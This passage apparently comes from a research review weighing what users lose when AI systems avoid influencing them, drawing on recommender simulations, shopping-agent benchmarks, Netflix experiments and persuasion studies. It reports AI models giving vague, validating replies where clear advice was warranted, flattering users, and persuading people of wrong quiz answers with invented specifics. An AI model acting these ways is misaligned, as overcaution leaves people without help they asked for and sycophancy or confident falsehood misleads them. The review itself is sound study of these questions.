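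In their main numerical example, a user who is firmly against something (−1) receives only content in favour of it (1). This user values content and stability equally (w = 0.5). Each block has eight recommendations, and the adaptive user drops three clicks whenever their opinion at the end of a block is at least 0.1 from their initial opinion. Applying the model's equations to these settings gives the following long-run values.

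| Policy | Clicks per block | Opinion at end of block | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| Decreasing | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 2 | −0.99 | 0.10 |

The policies ranked in the same order in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's simulation. The fixed policy gives the user the most content but reverses their opinion, which harms them more than the content benefits them. The decreasing policy fully protects their opinion but leaves them no content to enjoy. The adaptive user gives up three-quarters of the clicks and is still better off than under the other two policies. This ranking depends on how much the user values content (w). With the same settings, the fixed policy would be best for anyone with w above about 0.65.

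The adaptive policy's advantage also depends on when the model measures the opinion. The adaptive user's opinion rises to about 0.32 after the two clicks in each block, almost as high as under the fixed policy, then returns to nearly −1 over the six steps without clicks. A user who had to vote on the bill right after the second click would vote for it. If the model measured the opinion at that point, the user's utility would be about −0.55, the worst of the three.

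*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a follow-up, adds a social network and has users click with some probability. An adaptive user lowers that probability each time their opinion moves too far from x₀, and never raises it again. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would take the user beyond the limit, the probability eventually falls to zero. In that case, the adaptive user slowly quits and gets no long-run benefit from content.

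Quitting doesn't fully protect the user either, because friends who keep clicking pass on some of the recommender's influence. In a simulated population of 10,000, the opinions of adaptive users ended up close to those of people who had never clicked but still had social contacts. The adaptive policy was still better than the fixed one for users who cared enough about keeping their opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh suggest studying users who can increase their clicking again, which might restore some of the benefit.

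Both models count any movement away from x₀ as a loss, even if the user changed their mind after reading a good argument. The models can show what people give up to keep their opinions, but they assume that keeping them is worthwhile.

### Shoppers who don't yet know what they want

Many users have few settled preferences to protect. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a novice buying hiking boots. The novice can state a size, budget and colour, but doesn't know that boots come in different widths or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects where it is safe to walk. Asking the novice which lug depth they prefer doesn't help until someone explains what lugs do.

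Their model of such users, CoPref, borrows three categories from economics:

- Search features, such as price, need only a question, because the user already knows the answer.
- Experience features need examples, because the user knows what they like only when they see it.
- Credence features need an explanation. Few shoppers can choose between viscose and lyocell without learning how the fabrics differ.

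The same feature can belong to different categories for different people. Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. These results show that the help let people answer, but not that their answers were good for them or would last.

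The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which AI agents help simulated shoppers choose clothes, films or books. Each category has 100 shoppers, based on real people's purchases or ratings. The right answer is an item the real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then.

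The simulation tested five language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all of a shopper's preferences in advance, but shoppers who had to form their preferences during the conversation chose the right item with its help only 27.6% of the time. Part of this drop comes from the model having to ask about preferences. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions could uncover every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

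| Agent | Preferences formed (clothes / films / books) | Right item chosen (clothes / films / books) | Typical number of items researched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% / 40% / 38% | 42% / 46% / 20% | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% / 28% / 24% | 56% / 21% / 6% | 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% / 24% / 25% | 37% / 35% / 11% | 107 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% / 21% / 19% | 26% / 23% / 8% | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% / 19% / 18% | 33% / 15% / 1% | 96 |

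GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, helped shoppers form the most preferences in every category and did best on films and books, although it researched the fewest items. GPT-5.2 searched thoroughly, which helped with clothes but didn't make up for what its shoppers hadn't learned about films and books. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said.

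None of the agents volunteered explanations of technical features, so shoppers never formed the preferences that depended on them. The agents did show examples, but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, the share of preferences formed rose from 44% to 61% and the share of right choices from 36% to 46%. Both models tested with access to the shoppers' past purchases or ratings scored lower in all three categories than they did without it.

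The complete descriptions contained facts and no recommendation, yet they changed what shoppers wanted more than the agent's own descriptions did. A strict penalty on influence would therefore make the agent worse at its task by discouraging it from giving plain information, which seems the least objectionable kind of help.

### What an agent limited to questions would miss

CoShop didn't include an agent with a limit on influence, but its design suggests that such an agent would miss most of the relevant features. If it only asked questions, it could uncover only search features, which on average make up about 17% of the relevant features for clothes, 10% for films and 9% for books. Every agent in the table did better than that.

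Shoppers might lose fewer right choices than these percentages suggest, because a few features can be enough to identify an item. Saracay and colleagues started most shoppers with about one search feature fewer than an agent would need to find the target. One good question might therefore be enough for the agent to find it, although the shopper would still have to recognise it among the five recommendations. In a replay of that final choice, shoppers with all their preferences and complete descriptions picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first.

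*ACCORD* (2026) found a similar gap with different simulated users. Some of their preferences form only when an agent mentions a particular feature. For example, someone buying running shoes may want a carbon-fibre plate only after hearing that such plates exist. General questions don't bring out these preferences. In online shopping, the five models averaged between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1 for satisfying them, and between 0.71 and 0.84 for satisfying preferences that users already had but hadn't mentioned. The gap was narrower in travel planning, where there were only about 14 options for each booking. Prompting the models to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't consistently improve results. *ACCORD* didn't test a limit on influence either.

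### Why the results differ

Caution looks beneficial in the opinion models and harmful in CoShop, largely because they rest on different assumptions about users. In the opinion models, nothing can be better than x₀. In CoShop, the hidden item determines in advance what the shopper will want from each feature, so learning about a feature can only bring them closer to the right choice. An explanation of lug depth written to sell the most expensive boots would produce the same preference as an honest one. CoShop can therefore measure what users lose when an agent teaches them too little, but not what they would lose if it manipulated them.

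Each approach could fail the other's users. If a path-specific objective froze the boot buyer's preferences at size, budget and colour, boots with suitable lugs would score no higher than any others that matched those three, so the agent would have no incentive to explain the difference. If CoPref were applied to the person who opposed the bill, their move to 0.38 could count as discovering what they had wanted all along.

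A real user can resemble both. The schoolteacher may have a settled wish to help people but no opinion about night shifts, having never worked one. A designer could treat forming a new preference as a safe shift and penalise only changes to settled ones. An assistant could then describe a nurse's working week without penalty. But a misleading description could do as much damage as an attempt to change a settled preference, so the exemption would need a check on accuracy, such as the one Kanwal and Tran propose. None of these simulations tested such a rule.

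## Experiments with people: what recommendations, advice and persuasion are worth

The experiments in this section compared people who received recommendations, advice or persuasion with people who received a weaker version or none. The differences suggest what users would lose if caution about influence led to poorer recommendations, silence or a refusal to argue. None of the experiments penalised a system for influencing people, so they don't show how much a given penalty would change a system's behaviour in these ways.

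The experiments involved real people rather than simulated users. The researchers measured what participants watched, bought, answered or gave away, and sometimes how they rated the help.

### Two months of improvements at Netflix

Netflix periodically keeps a small share of its subscribers on an old version of its recommender to measure progress. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed one such test, which covered 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received every improvement Netflix released during the test, such as new training methods for the model that ranks titles.

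| Outcome | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive thumbs ratings | +0.57% |

For someone who watches ten hours a week, 0.37% is about two minutes. The control group still had a very good recommender, so the experiment measures what users lose when recommendations are two months out of date, not what they would lose with no recommendations.

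The updated system recommended fewer of the biggest hits and more moderately popular titles, and viewing shifted the same way. Users found more titles they liked, but the titles they played were no better on average. The share of plays that lasted 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues point out that the more titles people play, the less well the later ones suit them, so a recommender that prompts an extra play can lower the average without making any other choice worse. When they tried to adjust for this, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles suited users better or worse than the old ones.

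### Replacing personal recommendations

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated the effect of much larger changes. They built a statistical model of how two million Netflix users in the United States chose among about 7,000 titles, then used it to predict engagement under other recommenders. Engagement here means roughly the number of days on which someone watches something. The model predicted these losses:

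- 4% with matrix factorisation, an older method that infers tastes from patterns in who watched what, and which Netflix used about ten years earlier
- 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles
- 16% if the recommendations were random

These are predictions, because Netflix did not give anyone random recommendations for the study. They depend on the assumption that when the recommender showed different titles to similar users, the reason was unrelated to unobserved differences in what those users wanted. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch between had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured switching. This supports the model but doesn't directly test the 16% figure. Netflix employed or paid everyone who worked on the two studies.

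Carroll and colleagues also used random content as a baseline, to approximate natural preference shifts. A penalty heavy enough to force Netflix to recommend at random would, by the model's estimate, lead people to watch on about 16% fewer days. A milder penalty would probably reduce viewing less, since the system could still match people with titles that suit their existing tastes. The 16% figure is not comparable with the 30% loss in the 2022 simulation, which measured how well each chosen item suited the user. The simulated users also had to choose from the feed, whereas Netflix subscribers can search for a title or continue a series they have started.

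That freedom may also explain why the predicted loss is fairly small. Aridor and colleagues attribute about 80% of Netflix viewing to recommendations, but many people would evidently find something to watch without good ones. The share of viewing that starts with a recommendation therefore greatly overstates how much viewing depends on recommendations.

The model predicts that showing everyone the most popular titles would considerably reduce the variety of what people watch. Although a popularity list is not designed to steer any particular user, it still influences users by pushing all of them towards the same hits.

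Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people watch what the system recommends. They compared a user who receives a recommendation for a title with an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the difference in their chances of watching it came from the first user's existing interest, and about 7% from the effect a recommendation has on anyone. The remaining 42% arose because the system picks people who respond unusually strongly to the recommendation. Much of the system's value therefore comes from changing what particular people choose.

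However, a recommendation can change what people choose without changing what they prefer. The model represents a recommendation as a bonus that makes a title more attractive, and this bonus could reflect easier searching, useful information or persuasion. A penalty on preference shifts shouldn't affect easier searching, but the study can't show how much of the 42% would remain.

Zielnicki and colleagues list earlier studies that found personal recommendations also increase consumption on other services, including Google News, YouTube, Spotify and the film site MovieLens. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* also estimates whether customers benefit, using a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a uniform list of bestsellers with personal rankings. Customers searched and bought more. A model of their behaviour indicated a substantial rise in consumer surplus,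 the value of a purchase to the buyer minus its price, even though the retailer's algorithm also gave some weight to profit.

### When less use is the better outcome

Consumer surplus is a closer measure of welfare than hours of viewing, but like engagement, it depends on choices that the recommender may have shaped. Netflix's thumbs ratings are closer to stated satisfaction, but they apply to single titles, and a subscriber can like every episode and still regret staying up to watch them. Zielnicki and colleagues treat engagement as a good guide to long-term satisfaction and to whether people keep subscribing, but decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users.

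*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video service that tried to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service gave a higher ranking to videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. During the campaign week, users who were eligible to see these videos used the service 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than a randomly chosen control group. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

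Luo and colleagues argue that this happened because the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When the campaign showed these users more, they responded, and the system began recommending related videos. As evidence for this explanation, the researchers cite changes in users' feeds after the campaign and differences between users who had previously seen more or less of this content.

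The campaign succeeded by the measures in the Netflix studies, because people received content that suited them better and watched more of it, but it failed to achieve the platform's own aim. If the recommender had learned nothing from the campaign, people would have used the platform less and perhaps slept more. If a penalty on influence had the same effect, a fall in engagement would not by itself show that users were worse off.

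### Advice from an AI, from a person and from nobody

Advice is easier to compare with no advice, because researchers can leave some people to decide alone. Maier and colleagues did this in the donation experiment mentioned earlier, which involved 572 people. About a quarter of them acted as advisers. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decision if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no adviser.

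People rated the AI much more highly than the human advisers. Its scores were about 0.9 standard deviations higher for trustworthiness and for how convincing and how good its advice was, and the gap was slightly larger for rationality. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without any, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Judging by the reported margins of error, the effect of AI advice compared with no advice could have been anywhere from a £10 decrease in the average donation to a £1 increase, approximately.

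If the AI had said nothing, users would have lost a conversation they valued, but they might have donated about the same amount. This doesn't show that advice in general has no effect on decisions. The AI suggested a specific amount in 64% of its conversations, about twice as often as the human advisers, but both suggested donating about £36 on average. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the same question outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

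The paper concludes that the model accommodated users. It affirmed their intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged them outright. The experiment therefore shows what people gain from an agreeable adviser. A frank adviser might have changed more donations, but nobody could say whether those changes were improvements, because there is no correct way to divide the prize.

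The case of the schoolteacher considering nursing requires a different comparison, between an assistant that recommends something and one that only lists considerations. An experiment could randomly give people either kind of answer, then follow what they decided and how it turned out. None of the studies here did this, and it is unclear whether anyone has. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had raters assess replies by GPT-5, GPT-4o and Reddit users to 50 online posts about self-discipline. One question was whether the rater would seek advice from the same source again. Such ratings compare sources of advice but do not isolate the effect of making a recommendation.

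### Arguing for right and wrong answers

A quiz can show whether influence improved a decision. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. Some questions were trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one, and some asked for short-term forecasts. A fifth of the participants took the quiz alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Participants knew only that the persuader could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

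| Persuader | Answer argued for | Correct answers | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude | Right | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human | Right | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude | Wrong | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human | Wrong | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and some different questions, accuracy rose by 8.3 points with honest persuasion and fell by 17.5 with deceptive persuasion. The same ability to persuade produced both results, so suppressing it would remove the benefit along with the harm.

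Taking the quiz alone corresponds to having an assistant that stays silent. Whether silence is better depends on how often the assistant would argue for the right answer. If it did so with probability p, its average effect would be

12.2p − 15.1(1 − p)

points, which is positive when p is above about 55%. This threshold depends on the questions. People taking the quiz alone already got 70% right, which left less room for improvement than for harm. When Liu and colleagues excluded very easy and very hard questions, the gain was 15.3 points and the loss 10.9, which puts the threshold at about 42%. With DeepSeek's results, it would be about 68%.

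A reliable assistant would comfortably exceed any of these thresholds on general knowledge, so refusing to argue would leave its users worse informed. The calculation assumes that people respond to arguments the same way however often the assistant is wrong, which is unlikely. People would probably trust an assistant more if they knew it was usually honest, so they could gain more from its correct arguments and lose more from its rare mistakes.

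Liu and colleagues also compared the persuaders' language. Humans used hedging words, such as "maybe" and "probably", roughly 40% more often than the language models, but the frequency of these words did not predict whether quiz takers followed the advice. Words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", did predict it, and statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage in how often people chose the answer it argued for.

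This result suggests that adding "maybe" to a recommendation may not make it much less influential. A persuader who wrote that the painting was probably *The Scream* was still telling the quiz taker which answer to choose. However, the experiment did not randomise hedging or include noncommittal answers, and counting words ignores how people used them.

### Political arguments and charitable donations

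The quiz dealt with beliefs about facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested attempts to change what people support and what they do with their money. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

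The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to messages of about human length, sent at human speed. It had been writing almost 300 words per message and replying within a second. The limits reduced its effect on people's views by 4.2 points, to the same level as debaters who had received extra coaching. Its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37.

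Of these experiments, this one came closest to restricting an AI's influence, though its purpose was to explain why the AI was persuasive. The restriction also made the AI less appealing to talk to. On scales of 0 to 100, people gave ratings about 12 points lower for its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation were each 6 to 7 points lower. An assistant that kept its answers short to avoid swaying people might disappoint them in similar ways.

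However, feeling informed is a poor measure of being informed. In these conversations, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. People's sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. On average, some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Some of what people didn't get from the restricted AI may therefore have been misinformation.

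The fourth experiment used real money. People talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

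The two donation experiments seem to conflict, since ChatGPT had no detectable effect on the £97 decision. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to raise donations by giving concrete facts about what they achieve, whereas Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to give advice. The stakes also differed, and it is easier to give away part of a guaranteed £1 than part of a possible £97. Sample size alone can't explain the difference, because a rise of 21% of the prize would have been about £20, far outside the margin of error in the advice experiment.

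Neither result measures what users would lose if an AI refused to persuade them. Participants paid the extra 21 pence themselves, and most of the benefit went to the children whom the charity helps. Participants may have been glad to give, but the experiment cannot show whether that satisfaction was worth more to them than the money. They had not asked to be persuaded either, unlike the smoker who wants help quitting. An experiment on requested persuasion would need to recruit people who already had a goal and measure whether the AI helped them reach it.

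Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. If persuasion on request fades as quickly, users would lose little in the long run when an assistant withholds a single conversation. But the smoker might need regular encouragement, and could lose much more without it.

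### Harm from confident and flattering advice

The clearest harm in these experiments came when the AI argued for wrong answers, which lowered quiz accuracy by 15.1 points with Claude and 17.5 with DeepSeek. Participants deceived by Claude gave roughly a fifth fewer correct answers than they would have alone, and lost money as a result. The models made their false claims confidently and specifically. In one conversation, Claude cited the register of a monastery in Erfurt to try to persuade a quiz taker that Luther was a first name.

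People paired with Claude also became more confident than their results justified. Averaged across the questions where Claude was honest and those where it was deceptive, they answered about 69% correctly and their confidence was 79%. People who took the quiz alone scored slightly higher, at 70%, but their average confidence was only 67%. Someone using such an adviser for a medical or financial decision might feel less need to check its advice.

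Some participants learned to protect themselves. Claude's ability to mislead people fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its ability to persuade them of correct answers barely changed. After someone stayed confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice about 61% of the time instead of 73%. This defence depends on already knowing some of the answers. The schoolteacher has never been a nurse, so would have few opportunities to catch the assistant in a mistake.

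These losses came from models that the researchers had instructed to mislead. An assistant that tries to be right would cause such harm less often, though its mistakes could be just as convincing. The evidence supports checks on accuracy and overconfidence, but it supports a rule against influence only where an assistant is wrong so often that people would do better without its advice.

Flattery can do harm without any false statement. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, whose title reports that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". The donation decision could show a similar effect, because an adviser who agrees with everything can easily supply reasons for keeping the money. People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less on average than those with no adviser, which fits this concern, but the difference could easily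 be due to chance.

A reply that doesn't push can also do harm through flattery, because validating the user's feelings without taking a position can strengthen their commitment to a plan that should have been questioned. In the donation experiment, the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was (the correlation was about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers). If the schoolteacher had already half decided to resign, a sympathetic reply with no recommendation might encourage the resignation without seeming to influence it.

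## Observation of deployed assistants: when they decline to commit, and whether caution about influence is the cause

A sympathetic reply with no recommendation is a drawback of avoiding influence only if assistants actually reply that way and do so out of caution about influence. Logs of real conversations and comparisons with human advice mostly provide evidence about whether assistants reply that way.

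### Relationship advice from Reddit and from four models

*Recognition Without Authorization*, by Tom van Nuenen, compares human and AI relationship advice. Van Nuenen started with 32,630 posts written on a Reddit forum between October 2025 and January 2026, and kept the 11,565 that had at least one reasonably long reply with a vote score of 5 or more. The highest-scoring such reply to each post served as the human advice. Four low-cost models then received the text of each post, without its title or any instructions. They were DeepSeek v3.2, Ministral 8B, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

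In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top reply called this controlling behaviour, said she didn't need his permission to live her life, and told her to make an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano wrote that her frustration was understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

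The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as people did, so they seem to have recognised similar problems. They differed in what they told people to do, which van Nuenen measured by counting words. The leave ratio is

leave words / (leave words + stay words),

where leave words include "break up", "divorce" and "walk away", and stay words include "communicate", "compromise" and "couples therapy". The certainty ratio compares words such as "definitely" with hedges such as "maybe" in the same way. Another measure compares phrases that encourage action, such as "you can leave", with phrases that validate the person, such as "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard".

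| Measure | Top Reddit reply | DeepSeek | Gemini | Ministral | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts with a consensus for leaving | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Certainty ratio, all posts | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Action phrases per validation phrase | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the 153 consensus posts, at least 70% of the qualifying human comments used language about leaving. The models' average leave ratio on these posts was 0.46, a little over half the human figure.

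Human replies favoured action over validation by 5 to 1, while the models favoured validation by about 4 to 1. Most of this reversal came from added sympathy, since the models used phrases of empathy and validation at more than 100 times the human rate. A reply that opened with kind sentences and then clearly recommended leaving could still score badly, so this measure is better evidence of the models' tone than of whether they committed to a recommendation.

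Van Nuenen also had the models sort the posts into categories, to test whether difficulty identifying what a post described explained their caution. All four models chose a category involving harm for 891 posts. Their average leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for people. On posts where none of the models chose such a category, their average was 0.28. The models were therefore only slightly more likely to favour leaving when they all classified a post as involving harm.

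### How far to trust the word counts

Word counts ignore context, so "Don't leave yet" counts toward leaving, and advice to communicate a decision to divorce counts toward staying. As a check, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. Where both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which reply was more certain in 24 of 25 pairs, which favoured leaving more in all 20, and which used more therapeutic language in all 44. Their agreement supports the direction of the differences but not their size. In 30 of the 50 pairs, at least one of them saw no clear difference on leaving or thought the question didn't apply.

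Van Nuenen relies most on the 153 consensus posts. The gap between people and models grew as the agreement threshold rose, from 0.17 when half of the comments had to favour leaving to 0.34 when at least 80% did. Van Nuenen argues that if the models were merely uncertain, they should have moved closer to the human advice as the cases became clearer. He concludes that something in their training limits how directive they can be.

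However, the study used leave wording both to select the posts and to score the replies. A higher threshold selects posts where people used more of this wording, so the human score rises almost automatically. The models also became more directive on these posts. Their average leave ratio rose from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the 153 selected posts, and the human ratio rose by about the same proportion. The models seem to have favoured leaving about half as strongly as people did in both clear and unclear cases, which a fixed ceiling would not produce.

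### Why Reddit is only a yardstick

Van Nuenen chose the forum because its unusually blunt advice makes differences easy to measure, but does not treat that advice as correct. Votes reward certainty and make ambivalent replies less visible. Commenters hear one side of the story, don't know what the poster left out, and can't check whether the poster has anywhere to go. Their agreement may partly reflect how well a post fits a familiar story. Posts about controlling behaviour made up 28% of the consensus posts but 8% of the whole collection.

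Friends or counsellors would probably recommend leaving less often than the top Reddit reply does, so a comparison with them would probably show a smaller gap. The study also did not follow the people who wrote the posts, so it can't show whether they would have been better off with the human advice. Still, if the woman whose husband timed her shopping was in danger, a cautious reply suggesting couples counselling could have delayed her departure.

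### What people ask for

Some noncommittal answers may result from the way people ask. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, examined 16,447 opening messages from public chatbot logs in which people wanted help with a decision about their own situation. They used a language model to measure features of each message, such as its specificity, and grouped the messages into six styles, four of which show the main pattern.

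| Style of request | Direct answer | Clarifying question | Average number of options recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (the baseline) | 67% | 6.7% | 4.0 |
| Detailed requirements | 59% | 6.8% | 3.7 |
| Short, vague and personal | 44% | 11.9% | 2.7 |
| Long, with little useful information | 19% | 8.1% | 0.8 |

Across all six styles, just over half of the requests received a direct answer. Long requests with little useful information, 11% of the total, usually received neither an answer nor a clarifying question. The slight rise in clarifying questions was not statistically significant after Baek and colleagues adjusted for topic, model, length and source. The shortfall in direct answers appeared in every group of topics. The schoolteacher might get a reply with no answer or clarifying question after writing three paragraphs about a terrible term without mentioning savings, qualifications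 or the appeal of nursing.

The percentages for direct answers are approximate. Human coders checked six features and disagreed with the automated coding most on this one, although both coders found the same contrast for long, uninformative requests. People who write such requests may also have harder problems, and logs alone cannot rule that out.

The style of the request may have affected the Reddit comparison too. Van Nuenen removed the titles to avoid prompting the models to imitate Reddit, but writers often put their question in the title. Without it, some posts may have read as long accounts with no clear request, which could explain part of the models' reluctance. However, Baek and colleagues found the same shortfall among long requests that contained a question mark.

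In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined how much judgment people hand over to a model when they ask personal questions. Someone can ask whether a manager's criticism was unfair, or what would make it fair or unfair. The researchers call the first kind of request "oracle" use because it treats the model as an authority on a subjective matter. They used a language model to classify messages from two public collections.

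When people wanted to understand someone or judge whether behaviour was right, more than 90% of their requests were for a verdict or interpretation. When they were choosing what to do, only about 45% of requests were for the model to decide. The rest were for options, possible approaches or likely consequences. A list of considerations may be what those users asked for, so counting every such list as a failure would overstate the problem.

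Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages donated by 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude. After seeing a report on their own use, 24 of the 52 said they wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment. Another 22 leaned towards help reaching their own conclusions, and only six leaned towards being told what to do. Yet asking the model to make a decision was the most common type of personal request in their logs, although it ranked fourth in their own estimates. A designer deciding how directive an assistant should be would therefore reach different conclusions from users' stated wishes and from their actual requests.

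### Answers that decide too much

Many current models readily give verdicts. Cheng and colleagues classify a reply as oracular if it supplies an interpretation, a decision or a text for the user to send, instead of information that helps the user judge. GPT-5.5 gave such replies most often among the models they compared on the same prompts. On the newer of the two public collections, smaller open-weight models generally gave fewer than larger commercial models did. The four low-cost models in the Reddit comparison may therefore make assistants look more noncommittal than they are.

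An oracular reply can be correct and appropriately confident. A carefully explained recommendation that the schoolteacher spend a few days on a hospital ward would count as oracular. The concern is that people who are regularly handed decisions may stop practising making their own.

Two of the paper's experiments bear on this concern. In one, 520 people who faced a decision discussed it with either an acknowledged AI or a language model imitating a person, which they believed was another participant. Of the messages sent to the acknowledged AI, 20.0% asked it to decide, judge, interpret or write something for the user, compared with 11.1% of those sent to the supposed human. In people's opening messages, before they had seen any reply, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the style of the AI's replies may therefore have encouraged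 people to delegate more.

The other experiment lasted three weeks and randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The effect is small, but it suggests that a chatbot that takes sides can lead people to ask for more verdicts. Scoring only the quality of single answers would miss this possible benefit of restraint.

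### Developers' published rules

Developers' rules could explain noncommittal answers if they required models to avoid taking a position. OpenAI's 2024 default against trying to change anyone's mind is close to such a rule. thezvi's list of the same defaults also includes asking clarifying questions when necessary, expressing uncertainty, and being as helpful as possible "without overstepping". A model that followed all the defaults could reasonably give the schoolteacher a cautious reply, but it should also ask about savings and qualifications.

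*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the second version's rules, under which models should assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and treat almost no topic as off limits. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* gives the example of taxation, where the model should set out pros and cons without a built-in stance. The rules also forbid steering users by leaving out important perspectives, so a noncommittal list that omitted the strongest reason against a plan could break them.

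An assistant can be neutral about taxation without being neutral about whether a particular teacher should try a few days on a ward. But a model that learned to balance both sides of political questions might do the same with personal ones.

Users can change some of these defaults. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) aims to give users as much autonomy and freedom to customise the assistant as safety limits allow, and it lets users or developers override user-level and guideline-level defaults. thezvi lists the objective point of view as a user-level rule, so someone who wants a blunt opinion should be able to ask for one. The rule to give information but not regulated advice is set at the developer level, so a user may not be able to remove it.

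OpenAI and Anthropic both treat some forms of evasiveness as a fault, but frankness can conflict with other goals. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its overarching goals are too broad to dictate what a model should do in complex cases where those goals conflict.

Published rules are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. When OpenAI released that version, it reported that its models followed the rules significantly better than its best system of the previous May but still had considerable room to improve. A noncommittal reply might therefore result from a rule, a failure to follow one, or something the rules don't cover.

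### Possible causes of noncommittal answers

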